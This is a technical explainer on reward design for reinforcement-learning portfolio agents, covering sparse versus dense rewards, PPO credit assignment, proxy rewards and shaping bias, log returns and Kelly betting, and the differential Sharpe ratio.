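# Dense and sparse rewards in reinforcement learning for portfolio management

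## How a portfolio agent is trained, and how it is scored

Portfolio management means repeatedly dividing a sum of money among assets such as shares, bonds and cash. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to financial markets since the mid-1990s. *The Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Finance* (Pippas, Ludvig and Turkay, 2024) surveys 167 publications, nearly three quarters of them from 2016 or later.

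The designer of a portfolio agent must decide what the reward is and when it arrives. A dense reward arrives at every step, such as after each trading day, while a sparse reward is zero at nearly every step and usually arrives all at once at the end. Investors judge a strategy by a figure for the whole period, such as its final wealth. A sparse reward can be that figure, whereas a dense reward is often a proxy for it. The proxy is easier to learn from, but the strategy that maximizes it may not have the best final figure. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the same trade-off in industrial control, where a denser reward eases learning but may also create artificial local optima or bias the agent towards an inferior strategy.

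### The portfolio as a decision process

A portfolio agent's task is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Halperin, Kolm and Ritter, 2025), a guide for investment practitioners, defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward function and a discount factor. *MetaTrader* (Niu, Li and Li, 2022) applies the model to a portfolio of stocks. The state contains past prices and technical indicators for each stock, indicators for the whole market, and the agent's weights from the previous period. The action is a new vector of weights, each the share of wealth to put in one stock. The agent may also borrow stocks and sell them; without that option, the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The paper assumes that the agent is too small to move prices, so its action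 affects only the part of the next state that records its holdings.

After each action comes a reward. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. An episode is one run of the agent through a stretch of market data, for example 252 trading days, or about a year. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions from states, often with some randomness, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

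R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

over the episode. The literature calls this sum the "return", which invites confusion with the percentage gain on an investment; "total reward" is the safer name.

The Markov assumption is that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Halperin and colleagues note that a designer can often satisfy it by including enough information in the state. For example, if the reward includes a penalty for falling below the portfolio's past peak, the state has to include that peak. Otherwise, two situations that look identical to the agent will produce different rewards.

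### How PPO turns rewards into a policy

Many portfolio agents learn by a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly. A common one is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Pippas and colleagues count 14 publications that use PPO, the same number as for the most popular other method of its type.

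In each round of training, the agent runs its current policy for a while and records the states, actions and rewards. For each action, the algorithm then estimates an advantage, which is how much more reward followed that action than normally follows from that state under the policy. The normal level is estimated by the critic, a second learned function that predicts the reward still to come from a given state. The algorithm makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. It also clips the update. With the usual setting of 0.2, the objective stops increasing once an action with a positive advantage has become 1.2 times as probable as before. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the algorithm averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. The unclipped average was lowered by one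 task on which that version did far worse than a random policy. Finally, the algorithm refits the critic to the observed rewards, discards the data and starts the next round.

The timing of rewards affects how training changes the probability of each action. Suppose a portfolio gains 1.0%, loses 0.5% and gains 0.2% over a three-day episode. If each day's result is that day's reward, the rewards following the second action are −0.5 and +0.2, which sum to −0.3. If the critic had predicted 0.1, the advantage is −0.4 and the second action becomes less probable. If the agent instead receives the total of 0.7 as a single reward at the end, the same 0.7 follows all three actions. Without a critic to distinguish them, all three become more probable, including the one that lost money.

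### The figures that investors see

People judge the strategy by its reported metrics, which are figures for the whole episode calculated when it ends. Three are standard. Let Wₜ be the portfolio's value after day t and rₜ its percentage gain on that day.

Final wealth is starting wealth multiplied by (1 + r₁)(1 + r₂)…(1 + rₙ). The Sharpe ratio is the mean return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns. Analysts usually annualize the daily ratio by multiplying it by √252. Drawdown on day t is the portfolio's fall from its highest value so far, as a share of that highest value, and maximum drawdown is the largest such fall in the episode.

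The metrics measure different features of the same record. For example, a portfolio that gains 10% on two days and loses 10% on two others ends with 98.01% of its starting wealth and has the same Sharpe ratio, whatever the order. But its maximum drawdown is 19% if both gains come first, and 10.9% if gains and losses alternate, starting with a gain.

None of the three is a plain sum of daily results. Liu and Yang (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment*, note this of their own metrics, which are compound return, the Sharpe ratio and the ratio of mean return to maximum drawdown. Compound return gives little trouble, because logarithms turn the product into a sum. The Sharpe ratio has no such remedy, and a small example proves it. Set the risk-free rate to zero and consider three-day episodes:

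| First two days | Sharpe ratio if day 3 returns 2% | Sharpe ratio if day 3 returns 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 4% | 1.22 | 1.41 |
| 1%, 2% | 3.54 | 1.87 |

After the first history, the higher return on day three improves the ratio. After the second, it nearly halves the ratio, because a large gain after a steady run adds more to the standard deviation than to the mean. Suppose a reward depended only on the day and that day's return, and its sum ranked episodes as the Sharpe ratio does. By the first row, the reward on day three would have to be higher for 4% than for 2%, and by the second row it would have to be lower, so no such reward exists. A reward could match the Sharpe ratio's ranking only if it also depended on a record of past returns.

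This matters because much of reinforcement learning relies on adding rewards over time. Halperin and colleagues trace the field to dynamic programming, which breaks a long problem into one-step problems. This works because the total reward is today's reward plus the value of tomorrow's state. Ma, Liu and Xia (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, give two reasons why the method fails for the Sharpe ratio. The first is that the ratio is a fraction. The second is that its denominator measures risk, and a day's contribution to the variance depends on its distance from the mean, which depends on all the other days. Ma and colleagues find the best policy by solving a sequence of problems without the fraction, but only for finite sets of states and actions and an infinite horizon.

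"The Sharpe ratio of a policy" is also ambiguous. It can mean the average of the ratios for each episode, or a single ratio computed over all the days pooled together. Suppose the mean daily return is always 0.1%, and the standard deviation is 2% in half the episodes and 0.5% in the other half. The average of the ratios is then 0.125, while the pooled ratio is 0.069. The two definitions may well rank policies differently, so a claim that some reward maximises the Sharpe ratio is incomplete without specifying which definition is used.

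### What one payment at the end costs

Credit assignment means working out which of many actions caused a later result. A short calculation shows why this is difficult when rewards are sparse.

Suppose daily returns are independent with a standard deviation of 1%, and a certain action raises the return on its own day by 0.05% on average. The mean of n one-day observations has a standard error of 1%/√n. For the effect to be two standard errors above zero, 2 × 1%/√n must equal 0.05%, which gives √n = 40 and n = 1,600, so the agent needs about 1,600 one-day rewards.

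Suppose instead that the agent receives only the sum of returns over 252 days. If the days are independent, their variances add up, so the total has 252 times the variance of one day and a standard deviation of 15.9%. The effect of the single action is still 0.05%. The number of episodes required grows in proportion to the variance, to 252 × 1,600, or about 403,000.

The calculation assumes the agent already knows the normal return without the action; if it must estimate that too, both numbers rise by the same factor. Real markets have calm and turbulent periods, so both numbers are only guides to scale. They depend even more on what the agent is trying to learn. The 403,000 episodes apply to an action that occurs once in the year. Suppose instead that the same choice comes up every day, that the agent picks at random each time, and that the right pick gains 0.05% and the wrong one loses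 as much. Each episode then contains 252 trials, and the agent needs only about 6 episodes with daily rewards and 1,600 with yearly totals, which is still a ratio of 252. But if the agent picks once and keeps that choice all year, the effects accumulate to 12.6%, against noise of 15.9%, and about 6 episodes are enough under either reward. A year-end total is therefore a good way to compare two fixed policies, but a poor way to find out which day's decision made the difference.

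Reward-to-go credits an action only with the rewards that come after it, which removes some of the noise. With daily rewards, the first action of the year still has 252 days of noise after it and the last has one. The average is 126.5 days, so reward-to-go removes about half the variance. The figure of 1,600 is a best case even for dense rewards, because it assumes that the agent credits each action only with its own day's reward. With a single reward at the end of the year, reward-to-go removes no noise, because the whole reward comes after every action.

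A critic can do much more. The simplest estimate of the advantage is

Rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where V(s) is the critic's prediction from state s, Rₜ the reward for the action on day t, and sₜ₊₁ the state that follows. Take γ = 1, pay the year's summed return at the end, and include the running sum in the state. An exact critic predicts the running sum plus the expected gains of the remaining days. Overnight that prediction changes by the amount by which the day's return differed from its expectation, and by nothing else. The estimate then contains one day of noise, and the 252-fold handicap has vanished although the reward is as sparse as before.

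Nobody has an exact critic, so the algorithm has to fit one from the same noisy year-end totals. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, treat the choice of how much to rely on the critic as a balance between variance and bias. Relying on it lowers the variance of the estimates, but an inaccurate critic biases them. They consider bias worse, since an algorithm with biased estimates can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data. Their estimator has a setting λ between 0 and 1, and the PPO paper uses a version of it. At λ = 0 it is the one-step formula above, and at λ = 1 it uses all the later rewards and subtracts the critic's prediction only as a baseline.

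The discount factor raises a similar problem. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues use it to reduce variance further, but this neglects effects more than roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps away. With γ = 0.99, that is about 100 days. A reward at the end of day 252 then counts for only 8% of its size when the first action of the year is evaluated.

### Proxies, and how closely they can agree with the metric

These drawbacks explain why designers train on a proxy reward instead of the metric they report. Niu and colleagues use the differential Sharpe ratio, a per-step approximation to the change in a moving version of the Sharpe ratio, because the end-of-episode ratio would be a sparse reward. Liu and Yang find maximum drawdown cumbersome to minimise, so they substitute a measure based on the size of losing returns. That measure ignores the order of the days, which affects drawdown, so the proxy and the metric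 differ by definition.

Shaping bias is the resulting loss in the metric when the proxy has a different best policy. If J(π) is the expected metric of policy π, then

shaping bias = J(best policy for the metric) − J(best policy for the proxy).

A proxy can agree with the metric more or less closely. Suppose there are only three policies, A, B and C, and the metric scores them 1, 2 and 3.

| Agreement with the metric | Proxy scores for A, B, C | Correlation with the metric | Shaping bias |
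|---|---|---|---|
| Equal returns | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Same ranking of policies | 1, 4, 9 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Same best policy | 2, 1, 3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Correlation only | 1, 3, 2.9 | 0.84 | 1 |

With equal returns, the proxy's expected total equals the expected metric for every policy. An order-preserving proxy ranks all policies in the same order as the metric, but its values can differ. An aligned proxy only has to rank the right policy first. In the last two rows, the proxy with the higher correlation selects the wrong policy, while the one with the lower correlation selects the right one. A high correlation across the strategies someone happened to try is therefore weak evidence that maximising the proxy will select the right policy.

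An aligned proxy would be enough if agents always found the best policy, but they often do not. An agent that trained on the third proxy and never discovered C would prefer A to B, contrary to the metric. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) builds its definition on this possibility. It calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if, for at least one pair of policies, one policy scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. The paper proves that if all policies are allowed, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only when they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. The proof relies on the total reward being linear in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action. The Sharpe ratio is not linear in that way, so the theorem does not strictly cover it, but the result still gives little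 reason to expect a loosely chosen proxy to be safe. Over a finite set of policies, non-trivial exceptions always exist, so any claim that two reward functions agree depends on which policies the agent can represent.

Reward functions with the same best policy can differ greatly in how easy they are to learn from. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) drew about 10 million random reward functions for a small grid world and kept the 5,000 whose best policy was the intended one. A standard algorithm learned from these at widely different speeds. Making a reward dense does not guarantee fast learning either. In a second test, on a chain of 60 states, one dense reward did much worse than another because it left almost no gap in value between the best action and the next best.

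### Three reasons for a poor result

An agent with a disappointing record on new market data may have had the wrong reward, may have failed to learn, or may have learned the accidents of past prices. The shortfall splits accordingly. Write J for the metric on the training data. The distance from the best attainable J down to the agent's result on new data is the sum of

- the shaping bias;
- the difference in J between the proxy's best policy and the policy that the agent actually learned;
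- the difference between the learned policy's J and its result on new data.

The second term can be negative, because an agent that optimises a bad proxy poorly may score better on the metric than one that optimises it well. A stronger algorithm will then lower the score. Skalse and colleagues describe a typical course in which the proxy and the true reward rise together at first, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising. They cite an experiment by Pan and co-workers in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. If the true reward collapses while the proxy rises on the training data, that suggests a problem with the reward. A problem with the learning is more likely when the agent's proxy score is low and another policy is known to score higher on the same proxy.

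The third term is usually large in finance. In *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning*, Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents to trade eleven sector indices of the S&P 500 over five-year windows, then chose the best agent by its results in the following year and tested it in the year after that. One group of agents maximized the exact Sharpe ratio and the other the differential Sharpe ratio. In the training years the exact objective did clearly better, with an average Sharpe ratio of 13.33 against 10.51. In the test years the two groups scored 0.51 and 0.53, a difference well within the spread of the runs. Nägele and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. The test results alone would not show that the choice of reward had made a considerable difference in training.

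The credit-assignment arithmetic helps explain such a gap. Five years contain about 1,260 trading days, fewer than the 1,600 needed even in the best case to detect an effect of 0.05%. Training runs get more steps by replaying the same days. Replay averages out the randomness in the agent's choices but not in the prices, and with enough passes the agent can learn which weights happened to make money on which dates. Performance on new data may also fall partly because the market has changed. Pippas and colleagues list such change among the field's main difficulties, along with the shortage of historical data. A drop between training and test years does not by itself show how much comes from overfitting and how much from market change.

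## Daily log returns and final wealth

One dense reward has no shaping bias at all, provided that the reported metric is the logarithm of final wealth. This reward is the daily log return, ln(1 + rₜ), the natural logarithm of the factor by which the portfolio grew that day. The factor equals Wₜ/Wₜ₋₁, and the logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so over an episode of n days the rewards add up to

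If Wₜ is the portfolio's value at the end of day t, the daily log returns over n days add up to the log of final wealth minus the log of initial wealth: (ln W₁ − ln W₀) + (ln W₂ − ln W₁) + … + (ln Wₙ − ln Wₙ₋₁) = ln Wₙ − ln W₀.

When daily log returns are added up, the intermediate wealth values cancel, leaving ln Wₙ − ln W₀. This is the simplest example of a telescoping reward. Starting wealth W₀ is the same for every policy, so without discounting, the total reward from daily log returns differs from a single final reward of ln Wₙ by a constant. This holds in every episode and therefore on average, so the two rewards rank all policies identically.

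The earlier portfolio, which gains 10% on two days and loses 10% on two others, has log returns of 0.0953 twice and −0.1054 twice. These sum to −0.0201, and e^(−0.0201) is 0.9801, the correct final wealth. The percentages sum to zero, so a reward equal to the percentage gain would give this losing portfolio the same total as cash. Liu and Yang write out the same sum when they adopt log returns as a reward.

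### Log returns in a cryptocurrency market

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for the Financial Portfolio Management Problem* (Jiang, Xu and Liang, 2017) was an influential early use of this reward with deep neural networks. Every 30 minutes, its agents divided a fund among Bitcoin, which served as cash, and the eleven other cryptocurrencies traded most heavily on one exchange. The reward for each period was the log return after fees, divided by the number of periods, so the rewards added up to the average log return. Dividing does not change the ranking of episodes of equal length, but it puts episodes of different lengths on the same scale, which let the researchers train on short stretches of 50 periods.

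They drew recent stretches more often than old ones. With their settings, the chance of drawing a stretch halves for roughly every 289 days further back. Training therefore maximised an average of log growth weighted towards recent prices, which differs slightly from the log of final wealth over the whole history.

In three tests of about 50 days each, with a 0.25% commission, the three versions of the agent multiplied the fund by 6.7 to 29.7 in the first test, 4.1 to 8.0 in the second, and 21.2 to 47.1 in the third. The best competing strategy multiplied it by 4.5, 1.6 and 7.0. The agents also had the highest Sharpe ratios, although they were not trained to maximize that ratio. By the identity, the 47-fold gain corresponds to an average reward of 0.00157 per half-hour over 2,456 periods.

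### Expected wealth and expected log wealth

A larger final wealth always has a larger logarithm, but a gamble with a larger average wealth can have a smaller average logarithm, because the average of the logarithms is not the logarithm of the average. A deterministic policy has only one outcome on a recorded price history, so Jiang and colleagues can treat maximising the average log return as equivalent to maximising final value. The equivalence fails when future prices are uncertain.

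A simple bet shows how badly. A fair coin decides whether the money staked grows by a factor of 1.5 or shrinks by a factor of 0.6, and the player stakes a fraction f of current wealth in every round. Expected wealth grows by a factor of 1 + 0.05f per round, so it is highest at f = 1. Expected log wealth changes per round by

½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.5(1 − 0.4f) = 0.4(1 + 0.5f), and hence f = 0.25. For a player who starts with 1 and plays 252 rounds, the results are:

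| Stake | Growth of expected wealth per round | Expected log change per round | Mean final wealth | Median final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25% | 0.006 | 22.9 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0 | 504 | 1 |
| 100% | 5% | −0.053 | 219,000 | 0.0000017 |

A player who stakes everything has about a 3% chance of finishing with more than they started with. The enormous mean comes from a few extremely lucky runs.

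This conflict does not depend on when the reward is given. Daily gains in money also telescope, summing to Wₙ − W₀, so they provide an exact dense reward for expected wealth, and that reward favours the 100% stake. The designer has to decide which of the two metrics the investor cares about.

The difference depends on how volatile the returns are. For small returns, ln(1 + r) is close to r − r²/2, so the mean log reward is lower than the mean return by roughly half the variance. In the coin bet with a full stake, this turns a mean gain of 0.05 into a mean loss of about 0.05. For a stock portfolio with a daily standard deviation of 1%, the reduction is 0.005% a day, or 1.3% a year. The choice of reward matters much less for such a portfolio, unless the agent can borrow to enlarge its positions.

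In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) trained two PPO agents on this coin bet for 100,000 episodes. One agent's reward was the gain in money and the other's was the change in log wealth. Each agent then played 100 runs of 1,000 rounds, starting each run with 100. The agent trained on money finished with a median of 0.00025, and the agent trained on log wealth with a median of 5,645. The means were 115 and 15,883, so the agent trained on money did worse even on mean wealth, the average that corresponds to its reward. That result reflects the small number of runs. When Baumann and colleagues ran the same agent a million times, its mean rose to about 48,010 because the larger sample included some of the rare huge wins.

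The agent trained on log wealth had the right reward for long-run growth but did not find the best policy. A constant stake of 25% would give a median wealth of about 49,800 after 1,000 rounds, nearly nine times what the agent achieved. In some other runs, agents trained on this reward got stuck at a stake of zero.

Methods that maximise average reward per step still maximise the wrong average. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) note in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* that these methods still take an expectation over the coin tosses, and that an agent using them would still stake everything.

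### Kelly's rule and Samuelson's objection

The 25% stake follows from the Kelly criterion, the rule of betting the fraction of wealth that maximises expected log wealth. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable wire. If each tip is right with probability q and bets pay even money, staking everything maximises expected capital, but a gambler who keeps doing so eventually goes broke with probability one. Betting a fraction 2q − 1 of capital gives the highest long-run growth rate, so a gambler whose tips are right 60% of the time should stake 20%.

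Kelly chose the logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. He did not choose it to represent the gambler's feelings about risk. The same property makes the log return an exact daily reward, but only when gains are reinvested. Kelly contrasts this case with a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. That gambler should maximise his expected gain on each bet. A trading desk that invests a fixed sum every day and pays out its profits is in the same position, so its daily reward should be the plain gain in money.

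The economist Paul Samuelson persistently criticised the rule of maximising mean log wealth. In a 1979 article, reprinted as *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (2011), he granted that someone who follows the rule will almost certainly beat him if there are enough plays. He objected that his own tastes for risk were different, and that a high probability of finishing ahead does not make up for the outcomes in the remaining cases.

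Suppose an investor in the coin bet values final wealth W at −1/W, which penalises losses more heavily than the logarithm does. The best stake is then about 12.5%, half the Kelly stake of 25%. Because the rounds are independent, the best stake is the same for 10 rounds as for 10,000, so this investor has no reason to bet closer to the Kelly stake in a longer game. Kelly conceded that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the answer depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with having a fortune.

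In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, Ziemba (2016) defends Kelly betting in practice but accepts that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct. He reports 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, each with an expected gain of 14% on the money staked. From a starting wealth of 1,000, full Kelly betting reached a median final wealth of 17,269, but the worst run ended with 18. Betting half the Kelly stake lowered the median to 8,043 and raised the worst result to 145. It also reduced the share of runs that failed to finish ahead from 13% to under 5%.

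*On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the log strategy can take a very long time to pull ahead in risky ventures and undiversified speculative shares, although it can do so in a moderate number of plays when risk is low. In the coin bet, the 25% stake needs about 3,500 rounds to have a 95% chance of being ahead of the 12.5% stake, or 14 years at one bet per trading day.

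A designer who uses log returns as the reward therefore chooses a particular attitude to risk for the investor. Other choices are possible. *Portfolio Optimization under Recursive Utility via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps log wealth in the agent's state, partly because it adds up from day to day, but trains the agent on a different measure of value.

### Discounting and fees

The identity requires a discount factor of 1, but many papers use a lower one. *When News Gets Old* (2026), whose agent picks a stock portfolio each week, defines the reward as a multiple of the log return after trading costs and maximises the discounted sum. *The Enhanced Physics-Informed Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) also maximises a discounted sum, but its reward is the log return after trading costs, with no multiple. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is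 best, but discounting changes what the agent maximises.

Regrouping the discounted sum by dates gives

(1 − γ)(ln W₁ + γ ln W₂ + … + γⁿ⁻² ln Wₙ₋₁) + γⁿ⁻¹ ln Wₙ − ln W₀.

Apart from the constant ln W₀, this is a weighted average of log wealth on every day of the episode. With γ = 0.99 and 252 days, the final day's log wealth has a weight of 0.99²⁵¹, or about 8%. An investor who faced a 1% chance each evening of having to stop would want to maximise this average, but one who is judged at the end of the year would not.

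Discounting can reverse a decision. Suppose the fees for switching to a better portfolio immediately lower log wealth by 0.01, and the switch then adds 0.0001 on each of 252 days. Without discounting, the switch is worth 0.0252 − 0.01 = 0.0152. With γ = 0.99, the daily gains are worth only 0.0092, which is less than the 0.01 lost to fees, so the agent learns not to switch.

Leaving fees out of the reward causes the opposite error, too much trading. Jiang and colleagues write μₜ for the fraction of the portfolio's value that remains after the fees in period t. They calculate it by repeated approximation because the fees depend on the size of the trades, which depends on how much money remains after fees. The reward that adds up to log final wealth is the logarithm of the product of μₜ and the growth factor before fees. If the designer omits μₜ, the total reward exceeds the true log growth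 by the sum of −ln μₜ, which is larger for policies that trade more.

At a commission of 0.25% on each sale and each purchase, moving the whole fund from one asset to another leaves 0.9975², or 99.5%, of its value. If a strategy does this every day and earns 0.4% a day before fees, its rewards before fees correspond to wealth multiplying by 2.7 over 252 days, but the account loses 23%. In the first two cryptocurrency tests, three of the older strategies finished with 0.3% of their money or less. Jiang and colleagues attribute the poor results of many such strategies to the high commission and half-hourly trading.

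Some theoretical work, such as *Beating the Best Constant Rebalancing Portfolio in Long-Term Investment* (2025), avoids the problem by assuming no commission fees. The paper extends Kelly's rule to markets where returns depend on earlier returns, and defines the growth rate as the average log return.

### How far one action reaches

Credit assignment is hard when an action influences everything that follows, but a small investor's action influences very little. Jiang and colleagues, like Niu and colleagues, assume that the agent's trades do not move the market. Jiang and colleagues also assume that each order goes through immediately at the last price. Under these assumptions, today's weights affect later rewards only through the fees on the trades needed to reach the next allocation.

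Without fees, even this connection disappears, and the expected total is a sum of daily terms, each of which depends only on that day's weights and the information available. An agent that maximises each day's expected log return therefore also maximises the expected total, so discounting does no harm, even with γ = 0. It is then correct to give each action credit only for its own day's reward, as in the best case behind the earlier estimate of 1,600 one-day rewards, because later rewards add only noise. Discounting can still matter if the policy is too simple to choose the best weights for every situation, because the discounting then determines which days the policy fits best.

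If trades do not move prices, the recorded data also show what any other allocation would have earned. Jiang and colleagues could therefore test different sequences of actions on the same history, and improve the policy by following the gradient of the reward without random exploration. They also treat each period's reward as the full value of the action, with a discount factor of 0. With fees, this is only an approximation. Suppose a coin will beat cash by 0.3% over the next half-hour and then lag behind it. After a 0.25% fee, the purchase seems to earn 0.05%, but selling the coin costs another 0.25%, so the round trip loses 0.2%. The agent has to take the next step into account to avoid this trade.

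Large investors do move prices. A big purchase can make the rest of the order more expensive, and the price may fall back over several days, so one action can affect many later rewards. Log returns still add up to log final wealth, but a single day's return no longer captures the full effect of that day's action. Jiang and colleagues call the assumptions of no market impact and perfect order execution the main weakness of their work, and suggest that a critic might help the agent learn about longer-term market reactions. Both assumptions would become less realistic as a fund grew 47-fold in seven weeks. *Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management* (Filos, 2018) also assumes no market impact.

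Risk limits also let an action affect later returns. If a fund must move into cash after losing 10%, today's bet can determine whether the agent may invest next month. The identity still holds, but the agent has to consider any lost opportunities to invest as well as today's return.

The identity does not give the right target when the reported metric is maximum drawdown or the Sharpe ratio. In the third cryptocurrency test, where the agents made their largest gains, their maximum drawdowns were between 39% and 49%. A portfolio rebalanced to equal weights every period had a maximum drawdown of 16%, but multiplied the fund by only 2.4.

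## The differential Sharpe ratio

A dense reward for the Sharpe ratio needs a record of past returns, because no reward that depends only on the date and that day's return can rank episodes as the Sharpe ratio does. The differential Sharpe ratio summarizes this record in two numbers and sets each day's reward to the approximate change in a moving version of the Sharpe ratio. Moody and Wu used it as a performance measure in 1997, and Moody, Wu, Liao and Saffell developed it further in 1998. It is still the best-known dense proxy for the Sharpe ratio.

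### From moving averages to a daily reward

The two numbers are exponential moving averages, A of the returns and B of the squared returns. After each new return R, both move a fraction η, the adaptation rate, towards the latest observation:

A becomes A + ηΔA, where ΔA = R − A

B becomes B + ηΔB, where ΔB = R² − B.

With η = 1/252, the last year or so of trading days dominates the averages. The variance is B − A², so with a risk-free rate of zero the moving Sharpe ratio is

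S = A / (B − A²)^(1/2).

To find the effect of the latest return, treat the updated ratio as a function of η and differentiate it at η = 0. The average return changes at the rate ΔA and the variance at the rate ΔB − 2AΔA. The derivative is therefore

D = ΔA / (B − A²)^(1/2) − A(ΔB − 2AΔA) / (2(B − A²)^(3/2)),

which simplifies to

D = (BΔA − AΔB/2) / (B − A²)^(3/2).

Each step changes the moving Sharpe ratio S by roughly ηD, where the reward D is the differential Sharpe ratio. The undiscounted rewards therefore approximately telescope over an episode, and their sum multiplied by η is roughly the final value of S minus its starting value.

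For example, let A = 1 and B = 2, with returns in percent, so that the variance and S are both 1, and let η = 0.1. A return of 3% gives ΔA = 2 and ΔB = 7, and the reward is 2 × 2 − 7/2 = 0.5. The averages move to 1.2 and 2.7, and the variance to 1.26. If the next return is −1%, ΔA is −2.2 and ΔB is −1.7, and the reward is (−5.94 + 1.02)/1.26^(3/2), or −3.48. Reversing the two days gives a different total:

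| Returns | First reward | Second reward | Total reward | Exact change in S, divided by η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, then −1% | 0.50 | −3.48 | −2.98 | −2.18 |
| −1%, then 3% | −3.50 | 0.95 | −2.55 | −1.86 |

The order of the two days doesn't affect their ordinary Sharpe ratio, but it does affect the moving ratio, which gives more weight to the later return. The last column shows this effect alone. The approximation adds a further error, overstating the fall by about 37% in both cases.

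### Large gains and losing records

A second form of the equation makes the reward easier to interpret. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which the day's return exceeds A. Then

D = z − S(z² − 1)/2.

The first term rewards a return above the average, and when S is positive, the second penalizes an unusual return in either direction. The reward then peaks at z = 1/S, which corresponds to a return of B/A, or 2% in the example. Above that return, larger gains receive smaller rewards, and the reward is negative above about 3.41%. A gain of 4% receives a reward of −1, the same as a return of zero.

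The ordinary Sharpe ratio can also fall after a large gain, so this feature of the proxy comes from the metric itself. It rarely matters for a diversified stock portfolio. With a daily mean return of 0.05% and a standard deviation of 1%, S is 0.05 and the reward peaks at a return 20 standard deviations above the mean. For typical returns, which are far below that peak, the reward resembles the log return with a larger penalty for risk. For given A and B, and with returns written as decimals, D is a constant plus a positive multiple of about R − 2.5R², whereas the log return is about R − 0.5R². The peak matters for an agent that has memorised its training data. If such an agent reaches an annualised Sharpe ratio of 10, S is 0.63 and the peak is only 1.6 standard deviations above the mean.

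When the agent's average return is negative, the deduction becomes a bonus. If A = −1 and B = 2, a loss of 2% gives a reward of −1, but a loss of 4% gives a reward of +1. This also follows from the Sharpe ratio itself, since extra volatility brings a negative ratio closer to zero. An agent that has been losing money therefore has an incentive to gamble.

A variant of the reward removes the penalty on large gains. It replaces the standard deviation with the downside deviation d, the square root of the average squared loss, where days with gains count as zero. Liu and Yang apply the same expansion to the ratio A/d and obtain, in slightly rearranged form,

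(R − A/2)/d for a gain, and (R − A/2)/d − AR²/(2d³) for a loss.

With A = 1 and B = 2 as before, and d = 0.5, the two rewards compare as follows:

| Day's return | Differential Sharpe ratio | Differential downside ratio |
|---|---|---|
| −1% | −3.5 | −7 |
| 0% | −1 | −1 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2% | 1 | 3 |
| 3% | 0.5 | 5 |
| 4% | −1 | 7 |

The reward from the downside version keeps rising as the gain grows. A losing record is still a problem, because a negative A turns the penalty for large losses into a bonus. Saffell (2005), in *Knowledge Discovery for Time Series*, extended the original training method to downside risk and used artificial prices to compare the maximum drawdowns of traders trained on each ratio.

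### Why the total is not the Sharpe ratio

The moving ratio gives more weight to recent days, as the two-day example showed, and the effect is larger over a long episode. With η = 1/252 and five years of data, the last year carries about 63% of the weight in the final averages and the first year about 1%. An agent that maximises the undiscounted total therefore has little reason to do well in the early years, except through the fees and holdings it carries forward. With discounting at γ = 0.9, the agent judges each action mainly by the moving ratio over roughly the next ten days.

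How much the dropped higher-order terms matter depends on η. If returns are independent and normally distributed, the second-order term that the reward leaves out averages about 1.25η²S a day. A policy that keeps its Sharpe ratio steady at S therefore receives an average reward of about −1.25ηS a day instead of zero, and this penalty grows with the ratio. Raising the moving ratio from zero to S adds about S/η to the total reward, but only once, and the accumulated penalty exceeds this gain after about 0.8/η² days. At η = 1/252 that takes about 200 years, so the effect is negligible. At η = 0.1 it takes roughly 80 days, and in a much longer undiscounted episode the policy with the higher Sharpe ratio would receive the lower total reward.

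A small change to the formula can have a similar effect. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (Abbade and Costa, 2026) uses the reward with an added drawdown penalty, but prints the standardised form as z − Sz²/2, without the final S/2. The omission would not change the behaviour of an agent that maximises only today's reward, because past returns have already fixed S. In an undiscounted sum, however, it subtracts half the agent's Sharpe ratio every day. Over an episode longer than about 3/η days, these subtractions outweigh the reward for having raised the ratio.

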